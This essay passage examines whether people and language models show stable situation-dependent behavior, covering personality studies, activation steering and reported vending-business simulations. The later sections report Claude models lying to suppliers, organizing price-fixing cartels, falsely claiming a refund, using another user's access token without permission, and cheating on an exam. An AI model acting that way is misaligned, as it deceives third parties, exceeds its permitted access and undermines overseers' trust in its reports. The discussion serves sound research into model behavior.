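A better defense comes from the principle of fair play, which Applbaum himself considers the most promising argument for at least some deception. Under this principle, people who willingly benefit from a cooperative arrangement should accept its burdens too. Philosophers normally use it to show that someone has an obligation, but Applbaum asks whether it could also give someone a permission.

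Reciprocity is a fairly good defense of the owner's bluff about her limit. She doesn't treat the buyer unfairly by disguising it, because he is hiding that he could pay $950,000 and benefits from a practice in which both sides disguise their limits. If he could also insist on hearing hers, the price would settle near $800,000 and he would keep nearly all of the $150,000 that the two sides have to divide.

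Her bluff may be fair but unnecessary, because she could protect the owner just as well by declining to discuss limits. For her refusal to reveal nothing, she would have to refuse in every negotiation, including those in which the truth would help her. If sellers with high limits announce them and only those with low limits stay quiet, buyers will learn that silence means a low limit.

Fair play also permits much less than professionals tend to claim. It doesn't permit her to bluff a first-time buyer who has candidly told her the most he can afford, since he isn't benefiting from any practice of hiding what one would pay or accept. Nor does it permit her to lie about the roof, because lying about the building is a different practice.

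Even when the defense succeeds, she has still lied, and the defense justifies only her misleading this buyer on this point. If she sees the bluff that way, she has a reason to stop when the justification no longer holds, for example when the buyer turns out to be a novice. She has no such reason if she has persuaded herself that nothing said at the bargaining table counts as lying, and she may then go on to lie about the roof.

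### What observers infer from the pattern

People who know the negotiator in both settings will form their own opinions about why she behaves differently in each. Kammrath, Mendoza-Denton and Mischel (2005) studied how observers do this in *Incorporating If ... Then ... Personality Signatures in Person Perception*. In their first study, people associated each of five common trait terms, such as "friendly" and "shy", with a characteristic if-then pattern. In the second, people who learned about someone's stable pattern used it to infer that person's motives and traits, and their trait judgments depended on the motives they inferred. The third tested whether people also use such patterns when they judge the Big Five traits. Overall, the researchers concluded that people do take these patterns into account.

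Mischel gives the example of a man who is friendly to people with power over him and aggressive towards people under him. Most observers would conclude that he wants something from the powerful, so his friendliness would count against him as much as his aggression. The negotiator's acquaintances will likewise ask what she is after, and are unlikely to decide that she is 80% honest. Their answer will change how they see the honest part of her life as well as the bluffing.

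The experiments show how people reach such judgments, not that the judgments are right. Several motives would fit what her acquaintances have seen.

Perhaps she doesn't want anyone to be worse off for relying on her word. This motive would explain both her candor to colleagues and her bluff to an experienced buyer, who doesn't rely on what she claims about the owner's limit. It would also keep her from lying about the roof or inventing a rival bid that the buyer might treat as evidence of the warehouse's value. If a buyer said he had never done this before and asked whether $900,000 was really the lowest the owner would go, she would feel uncomfortable saying yes.

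Her bluff and her candor would also be consistent if both came from loyalty to the people who depend on her. But she would then reserve her honesty for her own side, which doesn't include the buyer.

Her honesty would look strategic if she wanted a reputation for it. Colleagues see her every day and talk to each other, so they are likely to discover a lie, while a buyer may meet her only once. A reputation for honesty is also useful to someone who occasionally wants people to take her word without checking. On most days she would behave exactly like a woman who is honest because she cares about the people who rely on her.

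Watching her deal with regular buyers might not settle the matter. If she is more truthful with someone she bargains with every month, she may be protecting her reputation, or the two may have come to rely on each other's figures. Her behavior would be better evidence when honesty leaves her worse off and nobody will find out if she is dishonest. The income that nobody could trace is evidence of this kind, provided she believed it was untraceable. So is the restaurant bill, if she was only passing through town.

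Her reaction to other people's bluffs also shows whether she believes the rule that was supposed to excuse her own, that bluffing about limits is fair between professionals. Suppose she learns after the sale that the buyer, who had sworn he couldn't pay more than $820,000, had $950,000 available all along. If she believes the rule, she should be amused or perhaps annoyed with herself, but not outraged that he lied to her.

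## Language models given one personality and several situations

Testing the negotiator repeatedly means waiting for new buyers, and she may soon guess what the test is about. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, avoid both problems. A researcher can hold a thousand separate conversations with one model, change a single sentence in half of them, and know that no conversation affects another. An if-then signature should therefore be easier to find in a model than in a person, if models have signatures at all.

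Many researchers gave models personality questionnaires and counted any change in the answers as a fault. Others saw models behave differently in different settings and took this for humanlike flexibility. Either could be right about a given model, but a changed answer is part of a signature only if the same change recurs on new occasions, and researchers have mostly not asked whether it does.

### How a prompt gives a model a personality

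A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developer first trains it on a huge amount of text, then trains it further to act as a helpful assistant. This training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the prompt, the text the model receives before it replies, changes.

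A company that uses a language model can put a role at the start of the prompt, such as buyer or tutor, and can add a personality. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, used prompts such as "You are an introverted person: reserved, quiet, and reflective". With different personality prompts, the same weights can produce a hostile buyer in one conversation and a kind one in the next. If the personality prompt changes along with the situation, a difference in behavior may show only that the model follows instructions. To look for an if-then signature, a researcher has to keep the personality prompt the same and change the situation.

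### One personality in four conversations

Han, Kwon and Gratch did this with ten personalities. Each prompt set one of the Big Five traits high or low, and each resulting agent talked to a partner that had no assigned personality. The conversations took place in four settings:

- In ice-breaking, the agent answered three casual questions, such as what it liked to do in its free time.
- In the negotiation, it played a buyer who wanted a refund from a seller, who in turn wanted a bad review taken down.
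- In the group decision, the two agents had to agree which of five artworks to rescue first from a museum fire, and began with opposite rankings.
- In the empathy task, the partner described something upsetting, such as failing an exam again.

The researchers measured personality by counting types of words, running a program that predicts traits from text, and having a language model play a psychologist and rate each conversation from 1 to 5. High and low versions of a trait differed most clearly in ice-breaking and less in the negotiation, according to both the program's predictions and the language model's ratings. In the group decision, they still differed strongly in the ratings but not in the predictions.

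The word counts hardly changed between settings. Agents prompted to be agreeable scored 10.3 for positive emotion words in both ice-breaking and the negotiation over a refund, while disagreeable ones scored 4.6 in both. By this measure, the agents behaved consistently across situations rather than showing an if-then pattern. The rating model, by contrast, had information about which setting it was judging, and it may have rated a sharp remark less harshly in a dispute than in small talk. Some of the apparent sensitivity to context could therefore come from the rater.

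What the agents did is better evidence than how they sounded. The table shows how often each agent reached an agreement with its partner.

| Prompted trait | Negotiation: high | Negotiation: low | Group decision: high | Group decision: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
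| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

The neurotic agent looks like a case from the summer camp. It agreed far more often than its calm counterpart in the group decision but less often in the negotiation. The paper doesn't name the model or give the number of conversations. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten conversations for each. If so, the two agents differed by only one conversation in the negotiation. The gap in the group decision would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but it is the largest of the ten gaps in the table.

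The agents' concessions give a little more support. Agreeable buyers gradually gave up more than 40% of the refund they had asked for, while disagreeable and neurotic buyers mostly gave up less than 10%. In the group decision, the researchers added up how many places each artwork had moved from the agent's first ranking. An agent that fully accepted its partner's ranking would score 12. Agreeable and open agents reached 6 or 7, about halfway, while their opposites stayed below 3.

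Han, Kwon and Gratch interpret these results through Whole Trait Theory, which treats a trait as the range of a person's momentary states, with a stable average. They conclude that the variations were "not random fluctuations but coherent adjustments". But they did not test whether the agents' profiles were stable, so they can't rule out random fluctuations. Even a stable profile might mean only that any personality can show more in small talk than in a dispute. The study also gave the agents no measured opportunity to lie, so we can't tell whether any would have bluffed about its lowest acceptable refund.

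### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

A changed answer is a sign of instability only if nothing relevant in the situation changed. The negotiator's answer should change when a colleague asks instead of a buyer, but not when only the day of the week is different. Several studies count both kinds of change as inconsistency.

In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire that scores each Big Five trait out of 60. They told the models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had gone through one of six life events, such as graduation or divorce. The scores barely changed over five repetitions without this information, but sometimes changed a great deal with it. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14,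 and its agreeableness and conscientiousness each fell by more than 12.

A model playing a newly divorced person should report more distress. If the same shift recurred each time, it would be an understandable if-then pattern in the model's answers. The effects of places are harder to justify. AutoGen, a software framework for building AI agents, scored nearly 20 points lower on conscientiousness in several places, though few people become careless because they are in a restaurant, for example. In this study AutoGen ran on GPT-4o-mini, which typically lost only about 2 points when used by itself. The signature, if there is one, therefore belongs to the whole system of model, prompt and software, so one can't assume that an agent will behave like the model it is built on.

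Yu and her coauthors also assigned GPT-4o-mini various personalities and concluded that these determine how far, and in which direction, events can move a trait. A divorce raised neuroticism by up to 6.2 points when the prompt had set it low, but lowered it by 2.7 when the prompt had set it high. The scale could explain much of this. Twelve questions scored from 1 to 5 give a total between 12 and 60. The model with low neuroticism started at 13.5, with almost no room to fall, and the one with high neuroticism started at 55, with little room to rise.

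Changing the order of the questions is a much better test of instability, because it shouldn't affect anyone's personality. For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) collected more than two million questionnaire answers, mainly from openly available models. They asked the same questions in 250 different orders and removed deliberate randomness by having the models always choose the most probable next word. Even in models with more than 400 billion weights, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

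For comparison, a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. That much variation makes it harder to compare two models, but it is little evidence that a model has no personality. Larger models varied less than small ones. Models that reasoned step by step before answering usually varied more, because they produced different justifications on different runs. Models assigned to play a Buddhist monk varied less than ordinary assistants, and those assigned to play someone with schizophrenia varied more.

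All of these are answers to questionnaires, whereas *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) looked at moral choices. The researchers put an irrelevant short story or picture before a moral problem. The story might be about a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell, and the model might then have to choose between helping the victim of a hit-and-run and ignoring him. The researchers calculated how likely the model was to choose the action that follows the moral rule, *p*(follow) / (*p*(follow) + *p*(violate)).

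In clear-cut cases, adding any kind of story, even a pleasant one, lowered this probability for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. Unpleasant stories lowered it by more than 30 percentage points on average, but most of that drop came from adding a story at all. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered it by at most slightly more than 10 points in any model. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant shift in most tests.

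The effect of unpleasant stories went in the same direction in most of the smaller models, so it is a fairly reliable pattern rather than random noise, but its trigger should be irrelevant. A negotiator who told buyers the truth about the roof except when the street smelled of garbage would also have a stable signature, and we could predict her behavior without having any reason to trust her judgment.

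### What models report and what they do

Another weakness of questionnaires is that a model's answers may not match its behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared the self-reported traits of 12 models with their behavior in tasks borrowed from psychology. To measure risk-taking, for example, they asked each model how many of 32 cards it would turn over when some carried penalties. To measure sycophancy, they asked for its view of a moral dilemma, then told it the user disagreed and checked whether it changed its answer. Each model completed each task 27 times, under different default prompts and settings.

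Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some large models scored higher, including GPT-4o at 68% and Qwen3-235B at 82%, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly better than chance.

This counts against using a questionnaire to predict what a model will do, but much less against models having dispositions. In people, risk-taking goes with extraversion, but a model could take risks in a regular way that is unrelated to extraversion. Self-reports are only weakly related to behavior in people too. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which self-reports and behavioral measures of the same trait correlated at only about 0 to .20. A general question such as "Are you cautious?" has no good answer for someone who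 is cautious with money and reckless on skis, so we should expect such questions to miss the people and models that have strong if-then patterns.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues found that prompting models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as much more agreeable, but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user. In the negotiation study, agreeable buyers conceded far more of their refund than disagreeable ones. These results seem to conflict, but the studies made different comparisons. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared agreeable models with ordinary assistants, whose training already makes them rather agreeable. The negotiation study compared agreeable buyers with ones prompted to be "critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious, hostile". Prompting a buyer with those adjectives is practically an instruction not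 to compromise, whereas prompting a model to be "kind" and "warm" gives it no guidance on what to think about a moral dilemma.

*The Personality Illusion* measures "honesty" by whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether the model stays equally confident when asked again. A model could do well on both and still lie in a negotiation, for example by inventing a rival bid.

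Most of the models in these studies, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. By October 2026 their developers had released much stronger ones. The larger models did better in several of the tests, which is some reason to expect newer ones to be steadier. But many newer models also reason before they answer, and reasoning made questionnaire answers less steady. Repeating the tests on newer models would show which effect is stronger.

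### Looking for the network inside the model

In a paper that appeared in August 2026, Liu and colleagues avoided self-reports by making models choose between two sensible courses of action. In one scenario, six bags of unsorted groceries are in the kitchen, and the model can sort them or just take things out as needed. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 3,200 such scenarios, 160 for each of 20 behavioral patterns, including organization, sincerity and willingness to take ethical risks. For each pattern, 40 scenarios ask what the model itself would do, 40 ask for everyday advice, 40 ask for advice about a task, and 40 have the model carry out a task. Liu and colleagues call these four settings registers, which are similar to roles.

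A model's profile in a register is its 20 scores, one for each pattern. When the researchers split the scenarios of one register in half at random, the two profiles correlated at .93 on average. Profiles from two full sets of scenarios should correlate at about .96, by the Spearman-Brown formula. Profiles from two different registers correlated at .76 on average, with a range from .37 to .97. The gap between .96 and .76 is too large to be explained by noise, so these models do behave somewhat differently when they advise than when they act.

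This is the best evidence so far that models have stable tendencies that depend on their role, but it isn't quite evidence of if-then signatures. The .93 correlation comes from following 20 behaviors through one register, whereas the summer camp study followed one behavior through several situations. Liu and colleagues also did not standardize the scores, so if every model tended to favor order and avoid ethical risks, the correlation would be high even with no differences between the models.

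One could still apply the camp researchers' method to each pattern, such as sincerity. Four registers are too few to judge any one model, but nine models and 20 patterns would give 180 profile stabilities to average.

Liu and colleagues then tried to change the behavior from inside. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers took pairs of short texts about the same scenario, one giving reasons to act in one way and one giving reasons to act in the other. They subtracted the average activations for the second text from those for the first, and averaged the differences over the scenarios:

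*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*(first way) − *h*(second way))

Here *h* stands for the activations, and *N* is the number of pairs. They scaled the result to a length of 1 and called it a behavioral mode axis, which is a direction in the space of possible activations. To steer the model, they added *c* × *v* to its activations at one layer while it worked on a new scenario. A positive *c* should push the model towards the first way of acting, and a negative *c* towards the second.

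Steering worked well in all seven models tested, which came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Without steering, the models chose the first way 21% of the time on average. Steering raised this to 83% in one direction and lowered it to 10% in the other. Axes made only from first-person scenarios also worked when the model gave advice or carried out tasks, though somewhat less strongly.

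The researchers also made axes from texts that stated only the action, without the reasons. These axes could lead a model to make the same choice for a different reason. With the axis made from reasons, Llama-3.1-8B left the groceries in their bags because this felt "more spontaneous and flexible". With the axis made from actions, it left them because it was "not really in the mood" to unpack. An observer couldn't tell these reasons apart from the bags alone, just as they couldn't tell from the buyer's $900,000 whether the negotiator was loyal or merely greedy. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice, but the two kinds of axis were also quite different internally, with an average cosine similarity of .37, where 1 would mean that they point the same way.

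It is tempting to see these axes as part of a stable network like the one in CAPS. The weights would correspond to the fixed structure, the activations to the momentary state, and a direction such as "flexible" to one of the units. Other recent work makes the comparison more attractive:

- Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use similar directions for 53 traits, because prompting alone doesn't reveal which behaviors a model hides or resists.
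- *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* reports that behaviors such as refusal and sycophancy share internal representations, and that changing one alters others asymmetrically. The links between CAPS units can be one-sided in the same way.
- *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* describes two internal dimensions, roughly how pleasant and how aroused an emotion is. Steering along them changes the emotional tone of the text and also how often the model refuses or flatters, much as affects influence behavior in CAPS.

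But the steering experiments show something closer to a trait than to an if-then link. The researchers applied the same steering in every register, and behavior shifted the same way in each. In Mischel's terms, they moved the elevation of the profile. An if-then signature requires that the situation itself turn a unit on or off, without outside steering.

Researchers could test whether a "sincerity" direction plays this part in a model that bluffs. They would first measure how active the direction is when a buyer asks for the lowest price and when a colleague asks. The direction would be a good candidate if it were less active with the buyer, and least active in the conversations where the model misled him. They would then hold it at its usual level during the negotiation. If the model stopped bluffing but otherwise bargained as before, the direction would be part of what produces the pattern.

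*The Assistant Axis* comes closest to studying one personality across several situations. It describes a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to its ordinary assistant character. Movement away from it predicts "persona drift", in which the model starts to behave in strange or harmful ways. Conversations that ask the model to reflect on its own workings often trigger this drift, as do those with emotionally vulnerable users. Keeping the activations within a fixed range along the axis made the model's behavior more stable. The paper therefore identifies triggers, an internal change and a way to block it, but for a model that loses its character. Nobody has yet shown the same for a model that keeps one character and applies it differently as adviser and as negotiator.

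Fixed weights alone don't show that a model has the structure CAPS describes either. Any computer program with fixed numbers responds to its inputs in a fixed way, including the small Llama model whose responses a story about a smell could change. CAPS requires units that interpret the situation and links that explain why a particular person responds as she does.

### Writing the network into the prompt

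Instead of looking for such a network, one can write it out. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, did this to simulate participants in psychology experiments. Their method, called SPIN, takes its design from CAPS and splits each decision into three separate requests to a language model:

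1. The model reads a description of the participant and turns it into a stable core, without knowing what the experiment is about. The core contains scores from 0 to 1 on five traits, such as fairness sensitivity and uncertainty aversion, and a list of rules that link a cue to a tendency. One rule might be that a risk of betrayal reduces cooperation, with a strength of 0.7.
2. The model receives the core and the situation, but not the original description. It produces a temporary state, with scores for things such as trust, conflict and the risk of being exploited.
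3. The model receives the state and the situation, but not the core, and makes the decision.

The program stores the core and reuses it in every situation, while the state is new each time. This procedure implements the CAPS distinction between structure and state. Each request starts with a blank context, so the participant's personality can affect the decision only through the state.

Deng and colleagues tested SPIN on two classic sets of experiments. In one, by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, people decided whether to cooperate with someone when they knew he had cooperated, knew he had competed, or didn't know which he had done. In the other, by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, students said how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought others were. The score for each published result, such as a rate of cooperation, was 1 − |*a* − *h*| / *B*, where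 *a* is the simulated result, *h* is the human result and *B* is the range of the scale, so a perfect match scored 1.

The researchers compared SPIN with five simpler prompts. Some gave the model the participant's age, gender and education, others gave it a whole life story, and some also had it reason before answering.

| Model | SPIN | Best simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | .846 | .811 |
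| Gemini-3-flash | .875 | .823 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | .869 | .770 |
| Qwen 3.5-max | .821 | .750 |

SPIN also beat every simpler prompt on each set of experiments. Leaving out the temporary state lowered the average score by .036 to .055, and leaving out the stable core lowered it by .021 to .033. Without the state, simulated participants gave nearly the same answer as one another to some problems that had divided real people. The states also changed in sensible ways, with trust lowest and the sense of being exploited highest when the other player had competed.

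Separating who someone is from how she sees the situation helps, at least in these two sets of experiments. It is less certain how much of the gain comes from the psychology. SPIN needs at least three requests to the model, while the simpler prompts need one or two, and the researchers say that comparisons using equal computation are still needed. When they kept the three stages but let the model write freely in between, scores on the Shafir and Tversky problems fell by .089 to .152, which suggests that the fixed lists of traits and states matter. For the drinking study, free writing did nearly as well, and slightly better with Qwen.

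The scores compare group results, such as the share of participants who cooperated. They don't show whether any one simulated participant has a recurring pattern, or whether that pattern matches a real person's. Deng and colleagues describe SPIN as a method for simulating behavior, not a validated model of psychology. SPIN also doesn't show that the language model has a stable core of its own, because the core is text that the program saves and feeds back to the model.

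One could write the negotiator into SPIN with two rules: she conceals the limit when an opponent asks for it, and she gives the true figure when a colleague asks. She would then probably bluff buyers and be candid with colleagues, day after day. Her pattern would be stable because her rules stayed fixed, just as the hypothetical people in Mischel and Shoda's computer program had stable patterns because the program never changed their links. We would learn nothing from it about how the same model would bargain for a client if nobody had written the rules.

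## Claude models as assistants and as business operators

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has had successive Claude models run a simulated vending business. The prompt gives the model a goal but doesn't tell it to bluff. Several versions of Claude have still lied to suppliers, although Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published rules against it. These models mostly work as assistants that answer questions and write code, so they resemble the negotiator who is honest outside her job.

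### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have in a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version distinguishes Claude's principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and the people who use it, from everyone else Claude deals with. A wholesaler who gets an email from a Claude model is not a principal, so Claude doesn't have to look after his interests in a negotiation, but it should be honest and considerate towards him. The constitution also compares Claude to a professional of high integrity, who would not deceive third parties on a principal's behalf.

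These rules are stricter than the ones for American lawyers. The constitution forbids even white lies, so a Claude model selling the warehouse could decline to discuss the owner's limit but couldn't claim that he would never accept less than $900,000.

The constitution applies its standard of honesty to sincere assertions, so Claude may still say false things when a user asks it to write a one-sided essay or play a villain. A business can also give Claude another name and personality, but Claude is supposed to keep its principles, and it may not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Role-play doesn't deceive the user because the user knows it is role-play. But a wholesaler who reads a false claim that his competitor charges $1.00 for a soda has no reason to think it is role-play, so the claim can deceive him.

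Under the constitution, Claude should also behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and act as if the consequences may be real when it suspects a test. So a Claude model can't excuse a lie by saying that the wholesaler was probably a computer program.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is less clear about third parties. Under its 2025 versions, the assistant should not lie to or mislead the user, but this is a default that explicit instructions can change. A wholesaler isn't the user, so the rule doesn't obviously protect him. The same versions also forbid the model to take illegal actions, which would cover fixing prices with competitors.

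Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied, while the newest Claude Opus model did. If written rules decided how models behave, the Claude models should have been the more honest negotiators.

### How the simulated business works

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The prompt names the agent Charles Paxton, who works for a company called Vendings and Stuff, and tells him that he will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the prompt also told the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximize that balance.

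The model searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email, and moves the goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model goes more than ten days without paying. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

Some of the suppliers are dishonest and quote absurd prices, or advertise one deal and then try to deliver another. Even the honest ones try to get as much as they can, and any supplier may go out of business. Customers can write in at any time to demand a refund. A model that bluffs a supplier may therefore be bluffing someone who is trying to cheat it. That makes the bluff easier to excuse, though Anthropic's rules don't make an exception for it.

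In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored on its own balance. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. Agents can start a price war or agree to keep prices high. Such an agreement is price-fixing, which is illegal in the United States.

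Models in such a long simulation can make false statements by mistake. They can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window, and over a simulated year they forget things and misremember prices. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window when the model wrote it, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Some lies probably don't meet this standard, but the false statements that do are hard to explain as mistakes.

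### What five Claude models did

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, earned an average of about $8,018, a record at the time. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* notes that it did so partly by deceiving suppliers about its past purchases and by telling a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't. According to Claude World, a site that summarizes Andon's findings, the model won a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from him. In fact, it had been buying from his competitors, and it placed only one more order with him.

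In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organized a cartel. The business magazine Inc. quotes an email in which the model told a rival that it and another agent were aligning on prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and invited the rival to join. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the model steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so. Andon found similar conduct in two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

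In May, Andon Labs' testers found none of the deception in Opus 4.8 that they had seen in earlier models (*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). The model still fixed prices, though less often. In one game it wrote, "is this 'collusion' something I'd get reported for?", concluded that the rules allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When it turned down a cartel, it tended to give reasons like "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had instead written, "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion." Andon Labs summed up the newer model as "Scared of getting caught" in *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026).

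Opus 4.8 was also bad at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Some of its honesty may therefore have come from a lack of skill or effort, since a model that hardly haggles has little reason to make up a competing quote.

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 went back to lying in June, falsely telling a supplier that a competing distributor was quoting a lower price. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

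Five games are too few to show much, so Andon also compared the two Claude models in other in-house business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Two models with the same underlying tendency would differ by at least this much about one time in ten, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails that were about coordination was more than twice Opus 4.8's, so the extra emails don't fully explain the difference in cartels.

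Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to get it to. Andon found that it refused, on ethical grounds, to do many things that seemed less harmful than what it did.

In July, Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competitors' quotes, and that it recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements. It also broke 11 truces with rivals across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. Broken truces are hard to read as a measure of character, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break, and breaking a price truce cheats the model's partners but helps its customers. Refunds are easier to judge, and Opus 5 paid its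 customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six simulated years.

The newest Claude model in the series, Opus 5.5, came out in September. It considered colluding about thirty times and never did. All six of Opus 5's games contained a cartel, and none of Opus 5.5's four did. Chance is a poor explanation for that difference, since dividing the ten games at random would produce this split only once in 210 times, but the change of rivals may have mattered. Opus 5.5 still refused refunds and lied to suppliers, with some care. Andon Labs found that in one run its reasoning started from the prices it had really paid and worked out figures about 79% as high. It then told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged roughly those lower prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. It told a competing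 supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

| Claude model | Lied to suppliers | Fixed prices with rivals | Average balance after a year alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes, as organizer | $8,018 |
| Opus 4.8 | None found | Yes, less than earlier models | Below Opus 4.7 ($10,937) |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Yes, as the only proposer in five games | Below Opus 4.7 ($10,937) |
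| Opus 5 | Yes | Yes, in all six games | $11,182 |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | No, after considering it about thirty times | $9,235 |

Opus 4.8 colluded but apparently didn't lie to suppliers, while Opus 5.5 lied but didn't collude. The two kinds of misconduct can vary separately, so "ruthless in business" isn't a single disposition that a model either has or lacks.

The table covers five models with different weights, so it shows that conduct changed between models, not how one character developed. We can infer little about any one of them from their shared name. Evidence for an if-then signature has to come from repeated runs of one model, and Opus 5's six cartels in six games are the clearest example of recurring conduct.

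### Honesty in other tests

Anthropic publishes a long report called a system card with each major model, which includes tests of honesty in many settings besides business. According to TechFeed, Anthropic said in July 2026 that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. The Arena results appeared within days, and a news story presented them as undermining that claim.

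But both findings can be true, because an average across situations can hide what a model does in one of them, as Mischel argued about people. Suppose a developer tests two models in 1,000 conversations each, of which 20 are competitive negotiations. The first model lies in ten of the negotiations and nowhere else, so its overall rate is 1%. The second never lies in a negotiation but lies in 20 of the other 980 conversations, so its rate is 2%. The developer could correctly report that the first model is less deceptive overall, but a company that used it to negotiate with suppliers would find that it lied half the time.

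Opus 4.6 also misbehaved outside the vending business, in a task that involved no negotiation or money. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that, according to Anthropic, researchers asked the model to submit a change to a software project without giving it the necessary credentials, and it found another user's access token and used it without permission.

According to the changelog of the same model's system card, Anthropic (2026) lowered the model's score on one difficult exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved detection system flagged three instances of cheating that the original system had missed. The correction is tiny, but any figure for how often a model cheats or lies counts only the instances that someone noticed, and this applies to Andon's results as much as to Anthropic's.

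### Four candidate triggers

Suppose a Claude model is honest as an assistant but lies when it runs the vending machine. Four features of the business might explain the difference: the model is negotiating, it has instructions to maximize money, it may believe the business is simulated, and it is unlikely to be caught. All four are usually present at once, as the possible triggers were in the negotiator's ten years of records.

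Comparing models doesn't separate the four, because every model gets essentially the same task. It shows only that the task doesn't force a model to lie. GPT-6 Astra never lied and made the most money, an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, from the same developer, lied to suppliers and made $14,428. The task must be bringing out something that only some models have.

If the negotiating role were the trigger, a model should mislead the people it bargains with and be candid with everyone else. Opus 5.5 comes close to this pattern, since it gave false price histories but refused to join cartels. Opus 4.6 fits less well because it also lied to a customer about a refund. Claude World reports that, at the end of the year, the model listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies. A customer seeking a refund for a bad product isn't bargaining the way a wholesaler is and has no reason to expect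 a bluff.

The instruction to maximize money would explain why suppliers, customers and rivals all suffer, and "whatever it takes" even sounds like permission. But the prompt presents the business as a business rather than a game, and the supplier's emails read like those of someone who hasn't agreed to play one. This weakens any argument that the model is only playing the game it was set, and that it deserves no more blame than people who lie in Diplomacy, the board game in which players make alliances and betray them. Carr's poker argument, which this applies to software, has the same weakness.

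The models don't take the instruction to maximize their balance literally. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, and Opus 5.5 turned down cartels that might have earned it more. The instruction may make a model more willing to do wrong, but it can't explain which wrongs the model chooses. It also can't explain the case of the borrowed access token, where there was no balance to maximize. That case suggests a broader trigger, such as any goal the model can't reach by permitted means.

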